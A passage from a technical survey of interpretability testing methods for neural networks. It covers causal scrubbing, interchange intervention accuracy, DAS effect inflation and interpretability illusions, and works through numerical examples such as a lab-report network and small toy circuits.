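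*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a similar example with numbers. A computation receives three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1. It should output the sum of all four, but its output is always 2 too high. Under a false hypothesis, the final number is irrelevant. When the tester replaces it at random, the error stays at 2 in half of the runs, rises to 4 in a quarter and falls to 0 in a quarter. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

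A tester can avoid this by comparing the scrubbed network with the original one input by input, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends. In the lab-report example, the two would disagree in 13.5% of runs. Redwood's researchers used the average because networks also contain noise, and they did not want to count a hypothesis as wrong for failing to explain it. That is reasonable for explaining why the network performs well overall. But to find out whether evidence produced a particular answer in the right way, we need the comparison for that input, because an influence that looks like noise on average may have affected that answer.

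A false hypothesis can even make a network look better than it is. For example, suppose a network plays a game where each question has two possible answers and it cannot work out which is right. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The two kinds of round are equally common, and saying "I don't know" scores 0. The network guesses in easy rounds and declines to answer in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points per round.

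Suppose the hypothesis is that the network has hidden access to the correct answers in hard rounds. The tester may then replace a hard question with an easy one if the network's guess on the easy question is the correct answer to the hard one. Half of the replacements for hard questions are like this, and each earns 10 points. The average rises to about 2.6 because the tester used the correct answers to choose the replacements, which gave the network information it lacks.

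### Why vague hypotheses pass

A more specific hypothesis usually permits more replacements, and each replacement could reveal a mistake. If every detail of the input matters under a hypothesis, it permits no replacements and always scores 100%. A high score therefore means little unless we know how much the tester was allowed to replace.

In the four-report example, a coarser hypothesis could include only two claims, that the report determines *S* and that *S* determines the answer. The tester may then take the whole state for *S* from any report with the same value of *S*. Since the word occurs exactly when *S* is 1, that report also agrees about the word. If the word affects the answer through the state, the score rises from 50% to 100%, and a network that reads only the word also scores 100%. The more detailed hypothesis exposed both networks because testing it required drawing the word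 separately from the test results. If the word's effect on the answer bypasses the state, the score under the coarser hypothesis is still only 50%.

Like swaps, scrubbing doesn't test what happens inside a step that the hypothesis treats as a single unit, so it misses the spilled tea if the spill has no variable of its own. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes, for example, that a hypothesis with one node that sorts a list is compatible with any sorting algorithm. To distinguish two algorithms, the tester has to give their intermediate steps their own nodes.

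However, more detail does not always lower the score. In the bracket network, one version of the hypothesis about the third head recovered 77%. When the researchers split that head's input into several parts and drew each part from a different string, the score rose to 84%. Some strings carried signs of imbalance that the hypothesis didn't mention, and mixing several strings diluted those signs. The researchers did not think the increase showed a better understanding of the network.

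Redwood's researchers also note that scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and that it distinguishes poorly between features that usually do. Their hypothesis that the first two heads in the bracket network check only the counts still recovered 88%. Adding the check for an opening bracket raised this to 93%, but they couldn't have identified the missing check from the lower score.

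Redwood Research also describes networks in which one part applies a rule of thumb and another suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. If the rule applies to every test input, the suppressing part only does harm. A hypothesis that leaves out the suppressing part then makes the rule look more effective, which can hide the hypothesis's other omissions.

The method is also limited because it requires inputs that agree exactly. If a location holds a continuous quantity, such as a probability, few inputs may share the same value, so there are few replacements to draw from. The same problem arises when a hypothesis concerns a rare combination, such as a particular name at several fixed positions in a text. Redwood's researchers also think it is inconsistent to allow only exact matches while accepting hypotheses with imperfect scores.

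Their proposed remedy is to let an opponent add details to a hypothesis and see whether the score changes. If an added detail changes it a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would expose the errors that cancel in the lab report. If an opponent specified that the word must stay the same, the pattern of errors would return for each kind of report. The average would remain 7.5%, though, so the opponent would still have to compare individual reports.

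The method also lets the tester rewrite the network's computation in any form that gives the same outputs on the data. This helps separate several quantities that one component carries, but it also lets the tester rewrite the whole network as a table of answers. A test then reveals little about how the network computes its answers, as with unrestricted alignment maps.

### What scrubbing tests and what swaps test

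In the addition network, with the base 1 + 2 + 3 and the source 4 + 5 + 7, a swap changes *P* = *X* + *Y* from 3 to 9, so the output should change from 6 to 12. But scrubbing can take *P* only from inputs where it is also 3, such as 0 + 3 + 8, so the output should stay at 6.

A location the network never uses would pass that single replacement, since changing it has no effect. But scrubbing also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. If the network kept *X* + *Y* somewhere other than the location named in the hypothesis, the replacements would destroy it and the output would be wrong. A successful run is therefore evidence that the routes listed in the hypothesis are enough to preserve the network's performance.

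A hypothesis can pass scrubbing even if some of the routes it lists don't matter. If a tester adds an unused variable to a hypothesis that already passes, the score will stay the same. Swapping that variable would expose the mistake, because the output would not change as predicted. Swaps are therefore better at finding variables that don't belong in the high-level model, while scrubbing is better at finding influences that the high-level model leaves out.

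Scrubbing also uses the high-level model only to decide which replacements are allowed, and never compares the network's answer with the high-level model's. A high-level model that answered "not infected" when *S* is 1 and "infected" when *S* is 0 would allow the same replacements as the good model and get the same score. Interchange intervention accuracy would detect the error because it compares the two answers.

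The methods also try different combinations of values. When several variables feed into the same step of the high-level model, scrubbing gives them only values that occur together on some input in the data. If two of those variables always agree in the data, scrubbing can't show what the network does when they disagree. A tester can find out by using a swap to set one and leave the other alone. But a swap leaves the rest of the base in place, including any side route, while scrubbing mixes the irrelevant parts of many inputs.

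Causal scrubbing can require a lot of computation because it follows each path through the graph separately, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. A tester can first check each variable with interchange interventions, then scrub the complete hypothesis to look for what it omits. The tester should report scores for individual inputs alongside both results.

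### How researchers use it now

Few researchers adopted the full method, but *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making replacement by values from other inputs a common alternative to replacement by an average. Researchers also turned to a narrower question. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), path patching tests only whether a given path matters for the task, not what information it carries. Automated searches for such paths have become standard, and causal scrubbing inspired one of them, ACDC.

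Other papers use smaller versions of the test. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines 11 channels, or groups of activations, that seemed to track the position of a piece of cheese. It replaces their activations with ones from other mazes, and compares the effect when the cheese is in the same place with the effect when it can be anywhere. It also replaces 11 randomly chosen channels as a control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) keeps a few channels and a quarter of the time steps from one recording and fills in the rest from another, to test whether the kept part is enough to carry information between spoken, mimed and imagined speech.

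Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, called its negative results its main contribution in a later review of Redwood Research's work. Those results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris thinks other researchers avoided the method because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad, though someone pointed out in reply that people have used it with some success on very small networks. One of the developers also regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but it was unclear whether the lower scores meant that an explanation lacked minor details or was too incomplete to be useful.

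## Reading partial fits and imperfect scores

Redwood's developers did not know how to interpret a score well below 100%, and testers who use swaps face the same problem. Pîslar and colleagues ask what it means if 70% of swaps succeed. The high-level model might be mostly right about the network or completely misleading. To find out which, a tester has to look at the swaps that failed.

### What goes into the score

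Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, relaxes the matching condition by allowing some failures. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a general version of this relaxation, called approximate abstraction. To get a number, the tester has to choose:

- a similarity measure, which compares the network's state after an intervention, translated into high-level values, with the state of the high-level model;
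- a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how often the test uses each one;
- a statistic, such as the average, which turns all the comparisons into one number.

For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average. The tester chooses the distribution of base and source inputs. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

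An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. One model adds two whole numbers. A cruder model rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. We can compare the crude sum with the exact sum, also rounded down. For 14 + 13, both are 20. For 17 + 15, the exact sum of 32 rounds down to 30, but the crude sum is 20. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits sum to ten or more, which happens 45% of the time if all last digits are equally common. The same pair of models, on the same inputs, therefore has an average error of 4.5, a largest error of 10, and an exact match rate of 55%.

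More recent measures involve the same choices. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) defines two versions of an error score. One samples interventions on the high-level variables and picks a matching low-level intervention for each, while the other samples low-level interventions and translates them into high-level ones. The same failure can be common under one version and rare under the other.

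### One network, four scores

In the lab-report example, suppose each test result is positive half the time, independently of the other. The tester moves the state *Z* from the source to the base. The network then answers according to *Z* on the source, while the model of good reasoning predicts an answer according to *S* on the source. These differ only if the source contains "urgent" and has at least one negative result. Three quarters of reports have a negative result, so if a share *u* of the sources contain the word,

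IIA = 1 − ¾*u*.

| Share of sources that contain "urgent" | IIA of the good model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4% | 97% |
| Half | 62.5% |
| All | 25% |

The network is the same in every row. Only the tester's choice of source reports changes.

A network that computes *S* correctly but fails on a random 3% of swaps would also score 97%, so a tester who sees only the average could easily mistake the deviant route for a good fit with a little noise. If half of the sources contained the word, the noisy network would still score 97% and the deviant one would fall to 62.5%, but a tester would try this only after suspecting that the word mattered.

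Some researchers define approximate abstraction by the largest error rather than the average, so that a failure counts however rare it is. The deviant network then fails as soon as the test allows one urgent source with a negative result, but the noisy network fails too, so this definition doesn't tell them apart. Drawing reports as often as they occur in practice doesn't solve the problem either. It gives a fair estimate of how well the good model predicts swaps between typical reports, but reports containing a rare word will still seldom be drawn. *PLOT* notes that a high IIA supports a proposed match on the pairs evaluated but does not establish an abstraction.

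### Finding the inputs on which a model holds

An early response was to look for a set of inputs on which the abstraction holds exactly, rather than rely on an average score. Geiger and colleagues (2021) studied networks that read two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their high-level model compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. They tested its variables one at a time.

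For each variable and each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples and swapped every pair in both directions, making about a million swaps. They linked two examples if both swaps succeeded, then searched for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. For almost all the variables, they found sizeable sets in BERT, which got 88% of the task right. The sets were much smaller in an LSTM, an older kind of network, which got 46% right.

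This method shows where the successes are, but a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set, so a little noise can break up a large set. Some successes are also poor evidence, because swapping a location the network doesn't use passes the test whenever the high-level model predicts no change. Geiger and colleagues therefore required each set to contain at least one pair for which the high-level model predicted a change, but one such pair is a weak safeguard in a large set.

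They also used only examples that the network answered correctly, so that its mistakes would not count against the explanation. This is usually sensible, but it would hide the fault in the lab-report network, which gives wrong answers only on urgent reports with a negative result. Once the tester discards those, five kinds of report remain, and every swap of *Z* among them succeeds. If the word instead affected the answer without going through the state, the test would still reveal the fault, because an urgent report with two positives would give the answer "infected" even with *S* taken from a report with two negatives.

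### Several models for one network

Pîslar and colleagues replace the single exact set with several models, each responsible for some of the inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used DAS at each layer to look for the individual numbers, the sums of each pair and the full sum.

Up to layer 4, *X*, *Y* and *Z* could be located separately, so the network had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the full sum could be located. The change in between was gradual, and every causal model except the full sum had an intermediate score. Among the sums of two numbers, *X* + *Y* scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and so can use *X*, but not *Z*, while it processes *Y*.

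The model with only the full sum scored 100% at every layer, including the early layers, which carried the three numbers but had not yet added them. So a perfect score at a layer doesn't show that the network has computed the sum by that point.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the intermediate scores that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs. The scores alone don't force this conclusion. A layer could also hold *X* + *Y* imprecisely for every input, and fail when a swap required more precision. To find out whether some inputs do fit one model and some another, they use the following algorithm:

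1. For each candidate model, link every pair among the 1,000 inputs with a weight of 0, ½ or 1, the share of the two swaps between them that succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how well connected they are. Add them to a set in that order, keeping the average weight within the set at or above a chosen threshold, such as 0.95.
3. Give the model with the largest set responsibility for those inputs, remove them, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
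4. When no other model meets the threshold, leave the remaining inputs to the model with only the full sum.

The threshold sets how faithful the combined model must be, as measured by IIA. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs assigned to a model with a real intermediate step. If every input goes to the full-sum model, the combined model is perfectly faithful but has zero strength. Assigning every input to the *X* + *Y* model maximizes strength, but more swaps fail.

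At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the threshold was between 90% and 100%, but the two did equally well at 80%.

A second task gave similar results. GPT-2 small had to evaluate the 64 logical expressions that join two truth values, each possibly negated, with "and" or "or", with a possible negation of the whole. The network might work from the inside out, or it might first push the outer negation inwards, turning "not (*X* and *Y*)" into "not *X* or not *Y*". At layer 10, no single causal model covered more than half of the expressions without a failed swap. A model that combined the value of *X* with its value after its own negation covered 75%, and one that combined the negation sign in front of *X* with the value of *X* after both negations covered 88%.

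These gains come partly from how the algorithm selects the inputs. It groups them by which swaps succeeded, so it would find some high-scoring groups by chance even if the failures were random. It also returns a list of inputs without a rule that explains why they belong together. And it computes the score within each group, so the score doesn't measure whether swaps between groups succeed.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address the first two problems in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They split the inputs according to which swaps succeed, then train a classifier to predict which group a held-out input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs.

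In one experiment, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(*C*1 and *C*2) or *C*3", where each *C* compares two symbols in the input. Li and colleagues deliberately tested the overly simple hypothesis that an early location already held the final answer. The IIA was about 78%. Swaps succeeded between inputs with the same value of "*C*1 and *C*2" but often failed when that value differed, because the location held only *C*3.

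If the location holds only *C*3, a swap gives the wrong answer when *C*3 is false on the source and "*C*1 and *C*2" differs between source and base. With each condition true half the time, the probability of this is ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 19%, so the expected IIA is about 81%. The missing step therefore accounts for most of the failures that a tester might have taken for noise. Li and colleagues then added "*C*1 and *C*2" to the model and repeated the procedure, which showed that an earlier location held *C*1.

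They also returned to the task of remembering which things in a text belong together. The procedure separated questions about the ends of a list from questions about the middle, a split that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by inspecting each position. A classifier using features of the network's internal state could pick out new inputs on which the position hypothesis had an IIA of 98%.

The last experiment by Li and colleagues shows why a high score within a group can mislead. They looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's state that represents the language spoken in a city. The IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a location the model doesn't use would also score well. They rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language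 in general. A tester should report how many successful swaps within a group were supposed to change the answer.

### When a part does more than the whole

A score can also be suspiciously high. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigates why swapping a learned part of a state often changes the output more than swapping the entire state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score for swapping the part found by DAS was two to three times that for swapping the whole state. The extra effect needs explaining because the whole state contains the part, yet researchers often take a larger effect as better evidence that they have found the variable.

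Tanyel and Ayvaz measure an effect by how far a swap shifts the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Replacing the whole input gives the total effect, *T*. At each location, they use whole-state patching as the reference, which copies the entire state from the source run. Because this involves no training, the network itself produces the effect.

The extra effect can arise with a state of only two numbers. Suppose the output is the sum of the two numbers, and the source's first number is 1 higher than the base's while the second is the same. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Now suppose DAS has learned a direction tilted 22.5° from the first number's axis towards the second's.

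| What the experimenter swaps | Change in the first number | Change in the second number | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The part along the learned direction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| The rest of the state | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.21 |

The second number is the same in both runs, but the swap along the tilted direction changes it, which affects the output. Also swapping the rest of the state would undo that change. Swapping the learned part has a larger effect than swapping the whole state only because it omits this correction, not because it isolates the variable better. Swapping the first number alone, which is the only thing that differs between the inputs, has an effect of exactly 1.

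In general, let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let *w* record how strongly the output responds to each number in the state. If the response is roughly linear, swapping along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the output by

(*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ).

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to *w*·Δ, the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others have a negative total. When all pairs of inputs share the same *w*, or all change the state along one line, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

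½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between *w* and the average change in the state. At 45° this gives the 1.21 in the table. In the tasks where Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle, its median was 79.7°, which gives about 3.3.

### What the training rewards

The training objective determines which direction DAS finds, within the limits the network sets on how large an effect a direction can have. The usual loss reaches zero only when the network is certain of the answer the causal model predicts. A direction that merely matches the effect of swapping the whole state does not produce that certainty, so training continues to favor directions with a larger effect.

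Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last state before the output. The input affects the answer only through this state, so copying all of it gives exactly *T*. DAS with the usual loss produced an effect larger than *T* in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times *T* depending on the model. They then trained DAS from the same initial directions to minimise the squared difference from *T* instead, and the effect differed from *T* by a median of 3%. Since only the objective had changed, this is strong evidence that the objective caused most of the excess.

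The whole state could have a smaller effect because it carries a second feature that pushes the answer the other way. In some CausalGym tasks, for example, the two sentences also use different nouns. Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural. DAS still exceeded *T* in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before.

Inside the network, most locations carry only part of the input's effect. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of *T*, but a tester who looked only at DAS would conclude that the network uses those locations. Training DAS towards *T* did not prevent its excess effect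 here, because *T* is too high a target for a location that produces only a fraction of it. Training towards the location's own whole-state effect removed most of the excess.

IIA can hide this problem because it measures only whether the answer changed as predicted. If whole-state patching already gives the predicted answer for every pair, a learned direction can't score higher, however much further it pushes the output. If whole-state patching misses some pairs, the extra push may look like better accuracy. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching at 8,800 of the 16,489 locations and significantly less accurate at only 30.

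### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a comparison in three steps wherever someone reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same location. Because a location may do more in combination with another, also measure what it adds when swapped together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger value.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
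3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the swap while holding the network's attention fixed, to see whether the effect depends on the network attending to different parts of the text.

The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which reads a short film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished" and judges the film. Effects are in multiples of *T*.

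| Location | Effect of DAS | Whole-state reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

By the reference, "sweet" is more important than "cherished", but the DAS effects alone give the opposite order. Holding attention fixed removes 89% of the DAS effect at "cherished" and none of it at the last state, so the same kind of excess can have different causes.

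Some published findings hold up under the check. CausalGym's account of how one model handles words such as "ever" still follows the locations where the whole state has its largest effect. In another published result, a direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, on a scale where the whole state scores 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran that experiment on the same model, they got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range from 85% to 137%, so the direction may not outscore the whole state.

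Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when the swap should produce the source's own answer. For example, moving *R*1 alone from a lab report with results 1 and 0 to one with results 0 and 1 should change the answer to "infected", but copying the whole state leaves it at "not infected". In such cases, a learned part of the state ought to do better than the whole. This limits the check, because these swaps are also the best way to distinguish an intermediate step from the finished verdict.

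A ratio of one also doesn't show that the tester has found the right variable. The lab-report network produces its answer through *Z*, so swapping *Z* can have exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state. The check would correctly find no inflation, but the state would still respond to "urgent".

### Could a score measure how far a belief rests on a reason?

An imperfect score might mean that the answer is partly based on the evidence, but only if basing comes in degrees.

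Whether justification comes in degrees does not settle whether basing does. Two jurors could both base their verdicts fully on the evidence they heard, and one verdict could still be better justified because that juror heard stronger evidence. People do call some beliefs more justified than others, and Hawthorne and Logins (2020), in *Graded epistemic justification*, observe that "is justified" has all the hallmarks of a gradable adjective. Logins argues elsewhere that this leads to a paradox, because justification also seems to be absolute, like being flat or empty, and absolute properties do not come in degrees. Logins resolves the paradox by denying that justification comes in degrees.

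The causal view gives a more direct reason to allow for partial basing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's reason may be a contributing cause or a sufficient one. If a juror convicted on fingerprints and testimony together but would not have convicted on either alone, each contributed to her verdict, and it seems natural to say that she based it partly on each. We might even say that she based it more on the fingerprints if they raised her confidence more.

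IIA measures how often interventions succeed across many pairs of inputs, while the juror's case concerns how much each reason contributed to one belief. A juror who relies on the evidence in 97 trials and on tea leaves in three does not base each verdict 97% on the evidence. Likewise, the lab-report network's 97% comes from the share of urgent reports among the sources. If a hospital wrote "urgent" more often, the score would fall, but the network would process an ordinary report as before.

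The size of an effect comes closer to showing how much an answer rests on a piece of evidence, because a tester can measure it for a single answer. The tester could change the fingerprint evidence and compare the fall in the network's confidence with the fall when all the evidence changes, which would give the fingerprints' share of the total effect. But the shares of different pieces of evidence need not add up to the whole. If the fingerprints and the testimony are each enough to make the network nearly certain, changing either alone has almost no effect, so both get a share near zero even though the verdict rests on them. McCain's definition of an actual cause allows for such backups, but it can't be used to measure how much each cause contributes.

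Even a good measure of causal contribution would not measure basing. Al's belief that he sees Sylvia could score 100% as a cause of his belief that his leg hurts, even if he did not base the second belief on the first at all.

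## Checking that the swap did not open a route the network does not use

Al's spilled tea connects two of his beliefs by a deviant route that exists without any experimenter, but a swap can also create a deviant route by putting the network into a mixed state. The network may then produce the predicted answer using parts that play no role when it runs normally. Such a false pass raises the score as much as any other success, but it isn't evidence of how the network usually reaches its answers.

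### One silent neuron and one disconnected neuron

An early example, which shaped the later debate, comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their network reads a number *x* and outputs the same number. Between input and output it has three neurons:

| Neuron | Activation on input *x* | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | *x* | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 |
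| Third | *x* | 1 |

Only the third neuron carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is 0 on every input.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5. Swapping the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But suppose a search such as DAS picks the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0):

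1. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding that part to the base state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This swap gives the same output as swapping the third neuron, for every base and source. The first neuron supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the tilted direction passes half of it to the second neuron, which can affect the output. Swapping only the first neuron or only the second would not change the output.

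Whole-state patching, the reference for learned swaps, also gives 5 if the tester copies all three neurons, so the comparison does not reveal the problem. If the tester copies only the first two, the output stays at 1. The reference therefore has to be the smallest component that contains the learned direction, because a larger one may include the route the network uses.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 small. After a text saying that Mary and John went to the store, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", the network should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. An MLP block in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads. It expands the state into 3,072 activations and then compresses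 them into 768 numbers. The earlier researchers had found no important role for this block.

The compression loses at least 2,304 dimensions, so the block has many directions that vary with the input but don't affect anything later in the network. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in this block and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the average log odds favor the wrong name.

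| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, and copying the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so testing on held-out data did not expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

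The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It also lies close to the direction that the later heads' attention is most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to swap because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it, whereas signals can bypass the MLP block.

They repeated the experiment on facts. In GPT-2 XL, a swap along a learned direction in an MLP block could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or copied all of the block's activations. This may explain why researchers could overwrite facts by editing layers that did not seem to store them.

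### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Inputs can make a network's states vary in directions that have no effect through the later weights, so a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part.

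Their example is the third neuron, which alone determines the network's output. Only part of its direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), lies along the output weights. A swap along this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This is only 20% of the full effect, so the check rejects the real cause. The same calculation gives 40% for the false direction, so in this example the check wrongly ranks it above the real cause.

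These percentages depend on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1 before it is swapped, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss for both the real cause and the false one. With only one output number, only one direction matters, and both remaining parts point along it. So neither version of the check can distinguish the real cause from the false one in this network, though the check may still be useful for a block with 768 outputs.

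A change of variables shows what the disagreement is about. If we describe the first two neurons by their sum and their difference, the network computes

output = *x* − *x* + *x*,

where the sum supplies the first *x*, the difference supplies the second, and the third neuron supplies the last. Swapping along the false direction changes only the first term, which gives *x*′ − *x* + *x* = *x*′ for a source *x*′. Described this way, the direction is a real cause whose effect another cause normally cancels. Wu and colleagues accept this description and see two ways of copying the input inside one network. As with McCain's conditions, what counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables.

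Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network. In GPT-2, however, a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components. They also expect such directions in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components, and find it implausible that all these blocks contain real causes that happen to cancel.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the effect. In the MLP blocks, the learned directions had an IIA of at most 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the task right. They regard this as a failure to find anything, compared with the roughly 85% they had reached on a reasoning task in another model. Makelov and colleagues preferred log odds because several components often contribute to the same behavior, and three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

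A tester who looked only at IIA would have discarded the direction in the MLP block, so this experiment does not show that a high score can be misleading. But the argument about disconnected directions doesn't explain away the comparison with the whole block. If the learned direction is a real cause, something else in the block must cancel its effect whenever the network runs normally.

### States that no input produces

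The swap gives the dormant neuron a value that it never has otherwise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats this as one case of a general problem, which is that interventions can produce states the network does not naturally reach. Suppose that the natural states of a layer fill a disc of radius 1, and that one input produces the state (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Taking the first number from the first state and the second number from the second state gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes has such pairs. In the paper's measurements on language models, swaps learned by DAS and two other common interventions all moved states away from the natural ones.

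Leaving the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, even if they use the variable. For example, if they use only the sign of an activation, replacing 5 with 2 changes nothing, even if 2 never normally occurs with the rest of the state.

An unusual state is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway. In the paper's example, a state has four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which feed three units. The network answers A if the units' outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. The third unit computes *a* + *b* − *c* − *d* and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The experimenter tries to turn B into A using a common alternative to a swap, which is to add the average difference between the A states and the B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

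| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions give the predicted answer. The first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The second does so through unit 1, as one of the natural A states does.

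An ordinary swap can fail in a similar way. Suppose the answer depends on the sign of *h*1 − *h*2 + ½*h*3 + ½*h*4, and the first two activations are always equal, so they cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping only *h*2 gives 1 − 3 + ½ + ½ = −1, which is the source's answer, even though *h*2 has no net effect on the answer when the network runs normally. According to the paper, such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

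A swap can also leave the answer right in the tests and wrong elsewhere. An extended version of the first network has a third answer, C, which normally can't occur while a certain context number is below 1. When the altered state activates unit 3, the network answers C once that number passes 0.75. A tester whose examples all keep the number below 0.75 will not see the error.

If an experimenter claims only that changing a state is enough to control the answer, that claim can still be true when the control works through unit 3. But to tell whether an answer rests on evidence, we need to know that the network itself uses the state to control the answer, and a route through unit 3 is an objection to that stronger claim.

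One remedy is to train the alignment map to keep each swapped state near the average of natural states with the same high-level values. On artificial data, a version of this training reduced the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. But this training penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway.

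### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a map can produce a false pass even without a disconnected or dormant neuron, by joining two directions that the network uses for separate purposes. One is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The other is a steering direction, which controls some output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the map uses differences along the first direction to move the state along the second, the network seems to choose the verb by the subject's gender.

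With a linear map that swaps one dimension, the new state is

*h* = *h*ᵇ + (*r* · (*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ)) *w*,

where *r* is the direction from which the map reads and *w* the direction along which it writes. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. A general linear map can choose *r* and *w* almost independently.

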